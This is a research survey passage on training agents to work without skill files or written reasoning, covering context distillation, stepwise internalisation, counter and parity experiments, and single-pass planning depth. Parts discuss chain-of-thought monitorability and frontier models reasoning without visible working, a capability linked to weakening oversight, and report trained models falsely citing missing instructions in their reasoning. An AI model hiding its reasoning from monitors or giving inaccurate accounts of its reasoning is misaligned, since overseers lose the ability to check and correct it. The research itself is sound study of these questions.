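SKILLC is built on GRPO and greatly improves on it, but GiGPO did about as well on ALFWorld with no guidance. On that benchmark, crediting individual actions better helped about as much as the files did. SIRI's gain on WebShop is more convincing because it is built on GiGPO and still beats it by 8.5 points.

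Skill1, the best agent that kept its guidance, still outperforms SIRI by 4.5 points on ALFWorld and 1.6 on WebShop. The two systems differ in many other ways, so this gap doesn't measure the effect of withdrawing guidance. *UniSkill* (2026) makes a more direct comparison by testing the same trained agents with and without their skills in unfamiliar ALFWorld rooms. They succeeded 98.2% of the time with the skills and 96.6% without, so the text still helped very slightly.

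### Copying guided runs, and citing instructions that aren't there

Context distillation is a simpler method that needs no RL. A model produces outputs with extra text in its context, then learns by supervised finetuning to produce the same outputs without that text. Developers used it before skill files existed. Meta, for example, had Llama 2-Chat generate responses under a safety instruction, then finetuned the model on those responses with the instruction removed.

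Liu, He and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-4B to work without a skill file. Before training, the model completed 39.4% of their ALFWorld tasks without the file and 67.5% with it. They then trained it on its own successful runs with the file, but removed the file from the training examples. The trained model completed 83.9% of the tasks without the file, compared with only 76.3% when the file had been left in the training examples.

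Training on any successful runs would produce some of this gain, so they compared two sets of 773 successful runs. The model reached 54.7% after training on unguided runs and 82.5% after training on guided runs with the file removed. This is good evidence that the file's benefit can remain after the file is removed. But guidance also let the model solve more of the training tasks, so the guided set may have included harder ones.

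In Crafter, by contrast, Paglieri and colleagues' agent did worse when they removed the plans from its training examples, perhaps because each plan depended on the situation in that game, whereas a skill file is the same in every example. Liu, He and colleagues also kept the agent's written reasoning in the examples.

That reasoning causes a problem the researchers call context misalignment. Suppose the task is to look at a laptop under a desk lamp, and the instruction in the file is to find the lamp first. During a guided run, the agent writes "According to the skill, I should find the lamp" and goes to the desk. The sentence is true at that point, but the researchers then delete the file and keep the sentence for the model to imitate, so training rewards the model for citing instructions it can't see. One of their trained 9B models, with no file in its context, wrote "According to the skills,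 I should first locate the desklamp" and went to the desk.

Across three benchmarks and two model sizes, the model mentioned the file at least once in between 18% and 75% of the successful guided runs. After training, it still did so in between 12% and 46% of the test runs, even though there was no file. Telling the model not to mention the file while it generated examples raised the rate in one test from 38.9% to 51.9%. In some runs, the model cited the instruction not to mention the file.

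Their correction, Context-Grounded Skill Internalization, finds the offending sentences before training. It first compares how likely each word is with and without the file:

Δ = log *q*(word | context with the file) − log *q*(word | context without it)

If the word "skill" has a probability of 0.2 with the file and 0.002 without it, Δ is log 100, or about 4.6. But the file also makes sensible plans more likely, so a high Δ isn't enough to flag a sentence. A small classifier combines the Δ values with the model's internal activity, which helps it distinguish "I should find the lamp" from "According to the skill, I should find the lamp". The researchers then either rewrite the flagged sentences or leave them in place and exclude them from what the model learns to imitate.

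These are the results of excluding the sentences:

| Benchmark | Model | False references before correction | After | Success before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 4B | 16.1% | 4.4% | 83.9% | 85.0% |
| | 9B | 33.9% | 1.8% | 82.8% | 85.8% |
| WebShop | 4B | 46.0% | 3.4% | 39.2% | 41.6% |
| | 9B | 12.2% | 1.0% | 46.8% | 47.0% |
| ARC-AGI-1 (grid puzzles) | 4B | 15.75% | 1.25% | 13.25% | 16.75% |
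| | 9B | 37.25% | 10.25% | 27.5% | 29.5% |

False references fell by 72% to 95%, and no change in success was statistically significant. For the 4B models, the excluded sentences made up at most 1.2% of the training text the models would otherwise have imitated. Excluding a similar amount of randomly chosen reasoning on WebShop left the rate of false references at 49.4%, so the reduction depends on which sentences are excluded.

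After 60 more RL updates, uncorrected models still made false references at 69% to 86% of their earlier rate, because a reward for success doesn't penalize such errors. These errors seem to come mainly from imitating guided reasoning. In Liu, He and colleagues' rerun of SKILL0, which learns from rewards instead, only 2.9% of runs contained a false reference. SIRI should largely avoid the problem too, because it copies only actions.

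On ALFWorld, most of the false references were also names of strategies from the missing file, such as "Destination First Policy", rather than claims that some instructions existed. This suggests that the model had learned parts of the file's wording and was writing them into its reasoning. SKILL0's instructions also tell the agent to reason step by step before every action. These agents could therefore write out much of the file's advice whenever they needed it, so their scores don't show that they can do without written planning. Removing a model's own reasoning steps is a different and harder test.

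### Familiar routines and unfamiliar tasks

Most of this evidence comes from benchmarks that repeat a few kinds of task. ALFWorld has six, and SKILLC's WebShop agent needed only one file for the whole benchmark. As in Crafter, an agent can master such routines without getting better at planning something new. The results support the claim that training can replace written guidance without lowering scores, but only for short procedures that the agent has practised many times.

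Some of the tests go beyond the training tasks, but most stay close to them. ALFWorld's "unseen" tasks take place in new rooms, and Liu, He and colleagues' 4B model did nearly as well there without the file (82.1%) as in familiar rooms (85.7%). But the tasks are of the same six kinds as in training, so the procedures in the file still apply. For Search-QA, SKILL0 trained on only two of the seven collections. Bamboogle is one of the other five, and on the remaining four the 3B model scored between 1.3 points lower and 3.0 points higher than AgentOCR.

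ARC-AGI-1 is a better test because the agent must work out a rule from a few examples in each puzzle, and the test puzzles were not used in training. The untrained 9B model solved 7.0% of them alone and 32.5% with a skill file. After training on guided runs with the file removed, it solved 27.5% without the file, or 29.5% with the correction. Most of the benefit carried over to new puzzles. However, this file gives general guidance on solving grid puzzles, and the agent still has to work out each rule in writing and with code.

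Liu, Ai and colleagues (2026), in *SkillCore*, tested a much wider range of skills. They selected about 10,000 good agent runs from real users in which the agent used a broadly applicable skill, such as systematic debugging, and edited out the skill and references to it. They then finetuned Qwen3-8B on the edited runs and compared it with the original model on 348 tasks, with the relevant skill withheld from both. Claude Opus 4.8, acting as judge, preferred the finetuned model's work 82.8% of the time overall and 82.2% of the time for the 120 skills absent from the training data.

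This could mean the model learned procedures general enough to cover skills it had never seen. But if it does equally well whether or not a skill was in its training data, it may simply have become better at agent work, without absorbing any particular skill. Removing the skills clearly mattered, because finetuning on the same runs with the skills left in gave a much lower win rate, 58.9%. Part of the reason may be that this second model tried to load a skill in 44.5% of the tasks. Each test allowed at most three rounds of work, so a wasted request would hurt its results. The tests also replayed recorded tool results instead of running the agent's actions, so they didn't measure whether the agent would have completed the task.

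Training without skills also made the models less likely to try to load them. Some skills contain information that a model can't be expected to know, such as how to use a company's private software. On tasks that needed such a skill, Qwen3-8B tried to load one 50.0% of the time before finetuning and 13.2% after. For a 72B model, the rate fell from 65.4% to 7.0%. Mixing in one run with its skills intact for every four edited runs restored the original rates but reduced the benefit of finetuning. The 72B model's win rate fell from 62.4% to 54.9%, not much better than even. The largest gains that Liu, Ai and colleagues highlight, 54.4% and 24.8% in the judge's score, come from models trained without this mixture.

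*Skill0.5* (2026) avoids this trade-off by training the agent to absorb general strategies while leaving task-specific instructions in the context. For unfamiliar kinds of task, these include instructions the agent never saw in training. This division seems sensible, since an agent can practise general strategies in advance but not the instructions for a task it hasn't met.

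## What is lost when written steps are absorbed into the weights?

An agent that has learned to work without a skill file may still write out its reasoning before each action. Training can remove that reasoning too, but this is harder because each step can depend on the previous result. Most research on the question uses arithmetic and small puzzles, because researchers can generate as many problems as they like and test a model on ones that differ from its training problems in a known way. That is hard to do with software repair or web shopping.

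### Deleting reasoning a few tokens at a time

Deng, Choi and Shieber (2024) introduced stepwise internalisation in *From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT*. They first trained a model to write its full reasoning and then the answer. Next they deleted the first few reasoning tokens from the training examples and trained the model further, repeating this until only the questions and answers remained. Several later studies adopted the method.

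For 12 × 34, the full example contains the partial products 48 and 360 and then the answer, 408. The digits run backwards, which makes the arithmetic easier for the model, so the reasoning reads "8 4 + 0 6 3". Deleting one token at a time removes the 8, then the 4, then the plus sign, and after six deletions the model has to go straight from the question to the answer. If *x* is the question, *z*₁ to *zₘ* are the reasoning tokens and *y* is the answer, the training loss after *s* deletions is

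−log *P*(*y*, *z*ₛ₊₁, …, *zₘ* | *x*).

They deleted eight tokens per pass through the training data. Each deletion suddenly changes what the model has to predict, which can destabilise training. To soften the change, they reset the optimiser (the part of the training software that sets the size of each parameter update) and occasionally deleted extra tokens ahead of schedule. Training was still fragile. Of two runs that differed only in their random seed, one succeeded and the other failed, and deleting 16 tokens per pass didn't work at all.

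These are GPT-2 Small's scores on multiplying two numbers of equal length:

| Training | 4 digits | 5 digits | 7 digits | 9 digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full written steps | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Steps gradually deleted | 100% | 95% | 95% | 99% |
| Answers only, from the start | 29% | 1% | 0% | 0% |

With nine-digit numbers, the written steps take about 246 tokens, and the model that had internalised them was 11 times as fast as one that wrote them out. With 11-digit numbers, the model could not learn to work without any written steps. A version that skipped some of them still scored over 70% and was four times as fast as writing out every step.

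The models kept much less of the benefit of written steps on GSM8K, a set of school word problems. Mistral 7B scored 68% with written steps, 51% after internalisation and 38% when trained only on answers, so it kept 13 of the 30 points that written steps had added. Phi-3 3.8B kept only 3 of 46. A likely reason is that multiplication follows the same procedure every time, whereas each word problem needs its own sequence of steps. Similarly, a skill file describes a procedure that is reused across tasks, while a task-specific plan is written for one task.

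A network's internal method can differ from the written one it was trained on. Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025), in *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, used stepwise internalisation to train a two-layer network on four-digit multiplication and examined its method. The written steps multiplied the whole first number by one digit of the second at a time and kept a running total. The network instead worked with pairs of single digits. Its first layer stored their products at earlier positions in the text, and its second layer collected those needed for each digit of the answer.

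This network solved every test problem, while one trained only on answers solved under 1%. The answers-only network learned the first and last digits but not the middle ones, which depend on many pairs of digits at once. Bai and colleagues then trained such a network to also predict the running total behind each digit of the answer, and it reached 99% without training on written steps. At least for multiplication, the steps seem to matter mainly as a guide during training. But all the test problems were of the same kind as the training problems, so the high scores don't show how well the internal method would work on other kinds of problems.

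### A counter that wraps round

Tsilivis and colleagues studied such a change directly. Their strict definition of internalisation requires the fast model to match the slow procedure on every input. Their weaker definition, which is closer to what training aims for in practice, requires only that the average errors of the two differ by at most a small amount ε on inputs from one chosen distribution. A model can meet the weaker definition and still fail badly on inputs that are rare in that distribution. It can also fail on different questions than the slow procedure does, as two agents with equal Pass@1 can.

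Their main test is a counter that wraps round to zero. If it counts modulo 5, starts at 0 and receives the inputs 3, 4, 1 and 2, it moves to 3, then 2 (because 3 + 4 = 7, which is 2 more than 5), then 3, then 0. A model that writes out its steps produces 3, 2, 3, 0, while a model that has internalised them writes only the final 0. The second model could get that answer by adding all the inputs at once to make 10 and finding the remainder.

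Both methods give the correct answer, but they require the model to learn different things. With written steps, the model adds one input to the current state at a time. Five possible inputs and five possible states make 25 cases to learn, all of them common in training. A model that adds 25 inputs at once must learn the right remainder for every total from 0 to 100.

Training covers those totals unevenly. Each training input is equally likely to be 0, 1, 2, 3 or 4, so 25 of them add up to 50 on average, with a standard deviation of about 7. Larger inputs are more common in the shifted test, so its average total is 80. Fewer than one training sequence in 50,000 has a total that high. A network that had learned the remainders only for totals between 30 and 70 would score very well on inputs like those in training but could fail on most of the shifted ones.

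Tsilivis and colleagues suspect something similar, that the network must learn to take remainders over many inputs at once and that ordinary training sequences may not teach it to do so robustly. They haven't confirmed this by looking inside the network, but their explanation fits the failures better than one alternative, in which the network adds the inputs in pairs and takes the remainder each time. That method needs only the same 25 cases as the written steps, so it should still work after the shift.

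### What the experiments found

The main experiments used four-layer transformers on counters of several sizes and on a puzzle about reordering three objects, where the order of the inputs matters. Each problem had 15, 20 or 25 steps. The researchers trained 30 networks with different random seeds for each combination and counted a run as successful if accuracy was above 95%. Memorisation can't explain the successes, because a modulo-5 counter with 25 inputs has about 3 × 10¹⁷ possible sequences.

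- *Answers only:* the networks failed to learn the tasks.
- *Written steps:* they succeeded on familiar inputs, and nearly as often on shifted ones.
- *Steps gradually deleted:* they often succeeded on familiar inputs, but much less often on shifted ones.

In one comparison, on counters modulo 3, 5 and 7, only about a third of the runs succeeded on familiar inputs when the researchers deleted the steps from the beginning of the reasoning. All the runs failed when they deleted from the end. Tsilivis and colleagues think this is because deleting from the end keeps moving the position at which the network has to do the hardest part of the calculation. Deng and colleagues had also found that deleting from the end worked worse.

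In two runs that the researchers followed closely, accuracy on inputs that differed from the training data fell gradually as they removed more written steps. So a model that still writes out some steps may already have lost some reliability, and a test on familiar inputs wouldn't reveal it.

Adding layers improved accuracy on shifted inputs for the modulo-2 counter, but the weakness persisted for the modulo-3 and modulo-5 counters.

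### Width, depth and shortcuts

A network that internalised 25 written steps by carrying out one per layer would need about 25 layers. Tsilivis and colleagues tested this on a modulo-7 counter with networks of 4, 10 and 25 layers, adjusting their width to keep the number of parameters about the same. At each of three sizes (5, 12 and 20 million parameters), extra width helped more than extra depth, and the 25-layer networks did poorly.

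This suggests that the networks found a shortcut, a method that reaches the answer in fewer successive stages than the written steps. Such shortcuts exist for every task of this kind, and the number of layers they need grows only logarithmically with the number of steps. A wide layer helps because it can do many parts of the calculation at once.

The comparison has a weakness, though, because the deeper networks also had fewer attention heads (the units that gather information from other positions in the text). At the largest size, for example, they had 86 per layer instead of 128. In a separate test, the number of heads strongly affected success. Narrow, deep networks may also be harder to train. Better evidence comes from networks with a single layer, which had no room to carry out the steps one after another. Some of them still internalised the counter.

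Counters modulo 11 and 13 were also harder to internalise than counters modulo 14, 15 and 16, but this pattern did not appear with written steps. Tsilivis and colleagues link it to a known fact about remainders that lets a network count modulo 15 by counting modulo 3 and modulo 5 separately and combining the results. A network can't split a prime such as 13 this way. They prove that a small network can represent the split method, but only conjecture that trained networks find it. If trained networks do find it, that would be further evidence that they don't copy the written steps.

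Whether a network learns a shortcut can depend on its training data. Lin, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers is Reasoning through Shortcuts*, trained a 12-layer network to answer chains of additions and subtractions without writing any steps. When the parts of each problem always appeared in the order of calculation, the network worked step by step internally, which the researchers confirmed with causal interventions. It had trained on problems of up to five steps, but it solved 99% of six-step problems and nearly 90% of seven-step ones.

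When Lin and colleagues shuffled the parts of each problem, the network learned to chain the numbers together with little regard for the variables. For *f* = 1 + 2 and *s* = *f* + 4, chaining gives 1 + 2 + 4 = 7, which is correct. For *s* = 4 − *f*, the right answer is 1, but a model that doesn't apply the minus sign to all of *f* will get it wrong. They found the same weakness in leading large models of the time when those models had to answer without written reasoning, so broad training hadn't removed it.

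### When a shortcut is exactly right

A shortcut can also be perfectly reliable. Tsilivis and colleagues prove this for a task called parity. The input is a string of *d* bits (zeros and ones), and only *k* of them affect the answer. The answer is 1 if an odd number of those *k* bits are ones, and 0 otherwise. The learner has to discover from examples which bits matter.

Learning this directly is hard because partial knowledge earns nothing. Suppose the hidden set has 12 bits and a model has found 11 of them. On random inputs the missing bit flips the answer half the time, so the model does no better than chance. Gradient descent, which improves a model through many small changes, therefore gets almost no signal about which bits to add. With 12 hidden bits out of 25, there are about 5.2 million possible sets. (Without errors in the data, a program could find the set by solving linear equations,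 so the difficulty lies in the way neural networks learn.)

Written steps break the search into easy pieces. The first step gives the parity of the first hidden bit, the next gives the parity of the first two, and so on. Suppose the hidden bits are the first, third and fourth, and the input is 1 0 1 1 0. The hidden bits are then all 1, and the written steps are 1, 0, 1. Each step adds only one unknown bit to the previous step, and that bit is easy to detect in the data.

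The theorem concerns a simplified one-layer transformer. With enough examples, and with probability as close to 1 as desired, training goes as follows:

1. The network learns to write all *k* steps correctly.
2. The researchers delete the first step. The network, which could already find the first hidden bit, now has to give the parity of the first two straight away, so it learns to include one more bit.
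3. Each further deletion adds another bit in the same way.
4. At the end, the network adds up all the hidden bits at once and outputs whether the total is odd or even.

The final network is correct on all 2*ᵈ* possible inputs, so it satisfies the strict definition. The time needed grows only polynomially with *d*. The network still uses a shortcut, because it never computes the intermediate parities.

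The theorem is consistent with the failures on shifted inputs. It concerns a network with a built-in part that tells odd totals from even ones for any total, so training only has to find the right bits. In the experiments, the network also had to learn how to turn totals into remainders, from examples in which some totals hardly ever appeared. Tsilivis and colleagues think this difference is the main reason for the mismatch between the theorem and the experiments. The theorem therefore shows that training can internalise a procedure without loss when the basic operation is already reliable, but it doesn't cover cases where the network must learn that operation too.

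In *Transformers Provably Learn to Internalize Chain-of-Thought*, Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had already proved a similar result for networks with several layers. They arranged the hidden bits in a tree, computed the parity of each pair, then of each pair of pairs, and deleted one level of the tree at a time. The computation for each deleted level moved into its own layer, so 16 hidden bits needed four layers. This looks like the layer-by-layer picture, which the width results count against. However, the researchers had fixed in advance which layer would handle which level, so the result doesn't show what an ordinary network would learn to do. The tree is also a kind of shortcut, since it replaces 15 successive steps with four rounds.

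### Finetuned planners on unfamiliar problems

Counters and parity each have a fixed procedure, whereas planning requires a choice at every step. *Chasing Progress, Not Perfection* (Huang, Cohn and Lipovetzky, 2025) tested whether a model can learn to make those choices from finished plans. In one of its tasks, Blocksworld, the model rearranges stacks of blocks by moving one at a time, and it can pick up a block only if nothing is on top of it. The model still writes out its plan, but the training examples don't show the search behind it, so finetuning has to build the ability to find a plan into the parameters.

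They finetuned Qwen2-7B on 4,000 problems from each of eight such domains, with plans of 3 to 16 actions. A plan was valid if every action was allowed and the last one reached the goal. It was executable if every action was allowed, whether or not it reached the goal. The 2024 preprint of the study gives these averages:

| Test problems | Valid plans | Executable plans |
|---|---|---|
| Same domains, familiar lengths | 99.3% | 99.8% |
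| Same domains, 17 to 32 actions | 34.8% | 42.3% |
| Two new domains | 0% | 20.1% |
| Two domains with misleading names | 0% | 0% |

In Blocksworld, the share of valid plans fell from 98.5% at familiar lengths to 13.5% at longer ones. The model must have made many more mistakes per action on the longer plans, because the extra chances for error in a longer plan explain only a small part of the fall. Even if all the familiar plans had been only three actions long, the same error rate per action would leave about 85% of 32-action plans valid.

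In the most informative test, the researchers kept the rules of two domains the same but gave the actions and objects misleading names. The model often repeated actions from its training domains regardless of the new problem. Its skill apparently depended, at least in part, on the familiar words.

Written reasoning didn't help this planner solve longer problems or problems in new domains, which complicates the lesson from the counters. In one variant, the model wrote down the conditions and effects of every action as it went. In the new domains, this raised the share of executable plans from 75.5% to 100%, but none of them reached the goal. On longer problems, the share of valid plans fell from 35.0% to 29.5%. (Both versions had trained on examples with the order of the descriptions shuffled, so the starting figures differ from the table.) Keeping track of the state helps a model avoid forbidden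 actions, but the model still has to work out which allowed action leads to the goal.

The length of the plans was part of the problem. When the researchers supplied the first 15 correct actions, so that the remaining plan was of familiar length, the score of a version that wrote both its progress towards the goal and the effects of its actions rose from 23.8% to 54.2%. That is still far below its score on ordinary short problems, so the model also struggled to work out the state after those 15 actions.

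Further training with reinforcement learning on a tenth of the long problems helped somewhat. The model then solved 41.5% of the other long problems and 12.5% of the problems in new domains. Supervised finetuning on the same problems helped less. The reward gave partial credit for matching part of a known plan, so the gain didn't come only from the model finding its own solutions.

*On the Generalization Gap in LLM Planning* (Belcamino, Attolino and colleagues, 2026) later found a similar collapse in a 1.7B model finetuned on ten domains. The model produced valid plans for 82.9% of new problems in those domains and for none in two others. Rewarding it for valid plans made training faster but left its score in the other two domains at zero. Wider training data may be more useful. *A Close Look At World Model Recovery in Supervised Fine-Tuned LLM Planners* (Emami, Qiang and Graf, 2026) found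 that training on random sequences of allowed actions generally taught a model the rules more accurately. These sequences cover more of the possible situations than optimal plans do.

All these planners are small models trained on a few domains, so their scores of zero are weak evidence of what frontier models can do. But the results show that a model can score near-perfectly on familiar problems while having learned almost nothing that transfers.

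### From counters to agents

An agent has an advantage over the counter models because it sees the result of every action. After an edit it can read the file, and after a test it can read the error message. These observations replace some of the written states, so an agent that stops writing its reasoning doesn't have to track everything in one pass. However, it loses any written record of what it intended to do next and why. That may matter little for a routine repair, but it should matter more when an early action makes sense only because of something planned much later.

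Large pretrained models also have general skills that a network trained only on counters lacks. A basic operation that is already reliable, like the built-in odd-or-even rule in the parity theorem, may still work well after the written steps are internalised. But the subtraction errors in large models are a reason not to rely on this. Agents learn the basic operations of their work, such as judging whether a patch is complete, from examples that cover some situations far better than others.

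Researchers could test whether the counter results extend to agents by comparing a trained agent with and without its written plan, first on tasks like those in training and then on tasks that differ in a controlled way. If internalisation has the same drawback for agents, the plan should help more on the changed tasks. The existing evidence is thin and mixed. EAGLET's plans helped more on unfamiliar tasks in ScienceWorld but not in ALFWorld. Thangarajah and colleagues' finetuned model lost most of its gain on other scaffolds, but trouble with tool calls could explain that loss.

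One network may also be able to offer both speed and reliability. Tsilivis and colleagues trained a network on examples with all, some or none of the written steps, each with a marker for the length of the answer. Depending on the marker, the network could then answer at once or write out every step, and it did better on shifted inputs when it wrote out every step. A network trained by gradually deleting the steps did not improve in this way when the researchers let it write again, so it had lost a reliable way of working as well as the habit of writing out the steps.

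An agent would then answer directly on routine tasks and write a plan on unusual ones, so someone or something would have to recognise the unusual ones. Mixing may also lower performance, as it did in SkillCore, where the agent lost part of what it had gained from training without its skills.

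## How far ahead can a model plan without writing anything?

An agent that acts without writing a plan has to fit any planning into the forward pass that produces its next token. If the second step of a plan depends on the result of the first, the network has to compute the second step in a later layer, so the number of layers limits how long a chain of dependent steps can be. Steps that don't depend on one another can be computed in the same layer.

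Writing lets a model reason for longer than a single pass allows, because the next pass can continue from what the model has written. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) explains that a standard transformer has no other route from its last layers back to its first, so sufficiently long serial reasoning has to pass through written tokens. Researchers have to measure how long the reasoning must be before writing is necessary, because this is hard to work out from the number of layers. Shortcuts such as adding numbers in pairs can fit many written steps into a few layers.

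### Path-finding in a single pass

*The Depth Ceiling* (Xu, Jettkant and Ruis, 2026) measured how far ahead a model can plan without writing anything, using a puzzle whose number of steps can be set exactly. The puzzle is a star-shaped graph in which *k* branches of *m* nodes each extend from a source node. The model receives the links between nodes in random order, the source, and a target, which is the last node of one branch. It must name the first node after the source on the path to the target.

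Suppose the source is node 4, the target is node 5, and the model receives these links:

8–5, 4–3, 2–9, 4–7, 6–10, 1–8, 7–2, 3–6, 4–1

The source is linked to nodes 1, 3 and 7. All three branches have the same length, so nothing near the source shows which is right. It is easiest to start from the target, node 5. Node 5 is linked to 8, 8 to 1, and 1 to the source, so the answer is 1. Each lookup depends on the result of the one before, and this counts as three steps in the study.

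The researchers trained each model on problems of a single depth and gave it only the correct answers. As in the parity task, training gives the network almost no signal until its whole method works, because a network that gets from 5 to 8 and stops there still has to guess among three nodes.

Guessing is right more often when there are fewer branches, so the study adjusts for this:

skill = (accuracy − 1/*k*) / (1 − 1/*k*)

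An accuracy of 70% is a skill of 0.4 with two branches and 0.67 with ten. The researchers tried 2, 3, 4, 5 and 10 branches, and credited a model with planning *m* steps ahead if it beat guessing with at least one of these branch counts (p ≤ 0.00001).

| Model | Training on the puzzle | Training examples per setting | Greatest depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small transformer (1.6 million parameters) | From scratch | 100,000 | 3 |
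| Qwen2.5-7B | Finetuning | 10,000 | 3 |
| Qwen3-8B | Finetuning | 10,000 | 4 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Finetuning | 2,000 | 4 |
| Qwen3-32B | Finetuning | 2,000 | 5 |
| GPT-4o | Finetuning | 100 | 5 |
| GPT-5.4, reasoning switched off | None | – | 5 |
| GPT-5.4, with three solved examples in its prompt | None | – | 7 |

Larger models handled extra branches much better. The small transformer failed with ten branches even at three steps, while Qwen2.5-7B solved those problems perfectly. But GPT-4o, which is far larger than the small transformer, could plan only two steps further ahead. Adding layers to the small transformer didn't raise its limit either. It had eight, and versions with 16 or 32 also failed at four steps.

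Some of these figures are probably too low. GPT-4o had only 100 training examples because of the cost of finetuning it. Xu and colleagues doubt that more data would help much, since accuracy drops from near-perfect to chance when the depth increases by one. But results near the limit were inconsistent. At five steps, Qwen3-32B solved nearly every problem with four or five branches but scored at chance with two, three or ten. Two-branch problems need the same lookups in a smaller graph, so the model could presumably do the calculation. It seems to have learned the method in some training runs but not in others, and more runs might have raised the limit.

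The strict threshold also misses some of GPT-5.4's ability. Without examples in its prompt, the model scored above chance at six steps with all five numbers of branches. With ten branches, it was right about 25% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. No single result passed the threshold, so the study puts the model's planning depth at five steps, but five above-chance results are unlikely to be luck.

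### Discovering a strategy and executing it

Models trained directly on six-, seven- or eight-step problems never did better than guessing. But Qwen3-32B, trained only on five-step problems, stayed above chance on problems of up to eight steps, with accuracy falling as the number of steps grew. It could therefore carry out a strategy on problems too long for models to have learned it from them directly.

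A network that has learned the method can follow a longer branch by repeating the same lookup a few more times, until it runs out of layers. Discovering the method from six-step problems is harder, because training has to get all six steps working together and doesn't reward the first five on their own.

Execution has limits too. Beyond their training depth, the models often named a later node on the correct branch instead of the first, like answering 8 instead of 1 in the example above. A model only guessing among the source's neighbours would never give that answer. Such answers made up 95% of Qwen2.5-7B's errors. It had evidently worked back from the target along the right branch and stopped too soon.

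Finetuned models got much further when their training examples included the written path back from the target. They needed only about 20 training updates to learn the task, and they solved 20-step problems almost perfectly. Xu and colleagues then tried to train the small transformer to use this method in a single pass, without writing the steps, by gradually deleting them from the training examples, a technique from Deng and colleagues. With two branches it reached six steps, up from three when trained on answers only, but with three or more branches it stayed at three steps or failed.

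Training on problems of different lengths seems to work even better. Saparov and colleagues showed in 2025 that small transformers trained this way could search at least 15 steps ahead in one pass. The network can learn a method on short problems first and then extend it to longer ones. Xu and colleagues trained each model on problems of a single depth to prevent this.

So five steps is not a limit on what finetuning can teach. An agent's training tasks usually vary in difficulty, so they resemble Saparov and colleagues' problems more than Xu and colleagues'. But GPT-5.4's general training presumably included problems of every length, and the model still failed at eight steps of a very simple procedure. Finetuning on results alone seems unlikely to produce deep hidden planning unless the training data includes easier versions of the task or written versions of the steps.

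Many agent tasks may not need such deep planning, because the result of each action often indicates the next step. The star graph has no such clues, so it is more like a task in which an agent must choose a database format to suit a feature it hasn't started building.

### Measurements on newer models

GPT-5.4 dates from March 2026, and later models can do far more without written reasoning. Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* tested 14 models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.5, on 43 benchmarks, using instructions and output formats that kept them from writing any reasoning before the answer. It estimated each model's time horizon, or how long people need for tasks that the model completes half the time. According to a summary by MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, the best models' horizon had doubled about once a year for six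 years, and GPT-5.5's was just over three minutes. The median forecast was that the best models' horizon could pass 7 minutes by 2028 and 25 minutes by 2030.

The UK AI Security Institute has since reported a much larger jump on mathematics problems. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the institute's findings, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved, without written working, problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The best model tested earlier had reached about 6 minutes. At one doubling a year, that increase would have taken nearly three years. The two studies used different tasks and different estimates of human time, so the 40-minute result can't be compared directly with the forecasts. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026) reports that several properties that make models easier to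 monitor are weakening, some faster than the institute's researchers had anticipated.

These times are weak evidence of how many dependent steps a model can plan. A student may spend most of the 40 minutes looking for a trick that the model recognises at once from its training. A model can also explore several approaches in parallel within a layer, while a person has to try them in turn. GPT-5.5 could solve half of the tasks for which o3-mini, an older reasoning model, needed about 1,500 tokens of reasoning. Many of those tokens were probably wording, checks and dead ends, so GPT-5.5 need not have carried out 1,500 steps in its layers.

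A model that answers without a chain of thought can still use many forward passes, because it runs one for each token of its answer. Some of Redwood Research's tasks required long answers or several turns of tool use. A model that starts writing a program straight away can work out the end while it writes the beginning.

The seven-step figure therefore comes from one model on one puzzle, and GPT-6 Astra might do better. The mathematics results show that models can do a great deal without written reasoning, but not that the gap between discovering a strategy and executing it has closed.

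### What written search added to a chess model

Older work on board games shows how much search can improve a model that already plays well without it. In *Mastering Board Games by External and Internal Planning with Language Models* (2024), Schultz, Adamek and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained a 2.7-billion-parameter transformer on text records of chess and three other games. Given a position, the model lists possible moves, predicts the chance of winning with each, and chooses one. It makes each prediction without exploring the moves that would follow.

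Playing this way, the model had an estimated chess rating of 2,923. Only 10% of the positions it met in testing were in its training data, and almost none of the positions between moves 20 and 50 were, so it could have recalled few of them from memory. Its layers had evidently learned to judge positions very well, but we can't tell from the rating whether they did so by looking ahead.

The researchers then added search in two ways. In external search, a separate program explored a tree of future positions, using the model to generate each position and evaluate it. This raised the rating to 2,988 with 100 simulations per move and 3,209 with 2,000. (The ratings come from matches against chess engines with known ratings. The researchers warn that the searching versions were too slow to play at the speed on which those ratings are based.)

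In internal search, the model is finetuned to write out the search tree itself. The search is "internal" because no outside program runs it, but it is still explicit planning because the tree is visible in the model's output. In one position, the model first rated a move that did not win as the best. It then wrote out the likely replies to its three best candidates and found the only winning move. The model played better when it was told to write a longer search, up to four moves per position and two levels deep.

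Search made an already strong network stronger, as it did with AlphaGo Zero. When the model wrote out its search, each position it wrote down became the starting point for another pass.

### Extra passes without words

Besides writing tokens, a model can get more passes by feeding its internal activity back in as input without turning it into words. Noci, Bachmann and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking into the Future*, developed a version of this at Apple called latent lookahead.

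Suppose a row of a four-by-four Sudoku reads _ 2 _ 4. The first gap could be 1 or 3. The third cell's column already contains a 1, so that cell must be 3, and the first must therefore be 1. An ordinary model fills in the first gap before it gets to the third cell. With latent lookahead, it works as follows:

1. The model processes the puzzle, but instead of choosing a token, it takes the vector from its last layer and adds it to the input.
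2. It runs again, producing another vector, and repeats this a set number of times, called τ.
3. During training, each vector has to predict a different future token. The first predicts the next token, the second the one after that, and so on.
4. The vectors can all draw on one another, so what the model works out about the third cell can change its prediction for the first.
5. The model then writes the next token, using the revised first vector.

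The researchers trained two-layer transformers from scratch. They compared the method with ordinary training and with "pause" tokens, which are blank tokens that give the model extra computation but no instruction to look ahead.

| Task | Ordinary training | Pause tokens | Latent lookahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4×4 Sudoku | 78.0% | 86.0% | 93.5% |
| 9×9 Sudoku | 12.5% | 12.5% | 35.5% |
| ProsQA (following links in a graph) | 80.5% | 82.5% | 91.8% |
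| Mazes | 18.5% | 19.5% | 21.5% |

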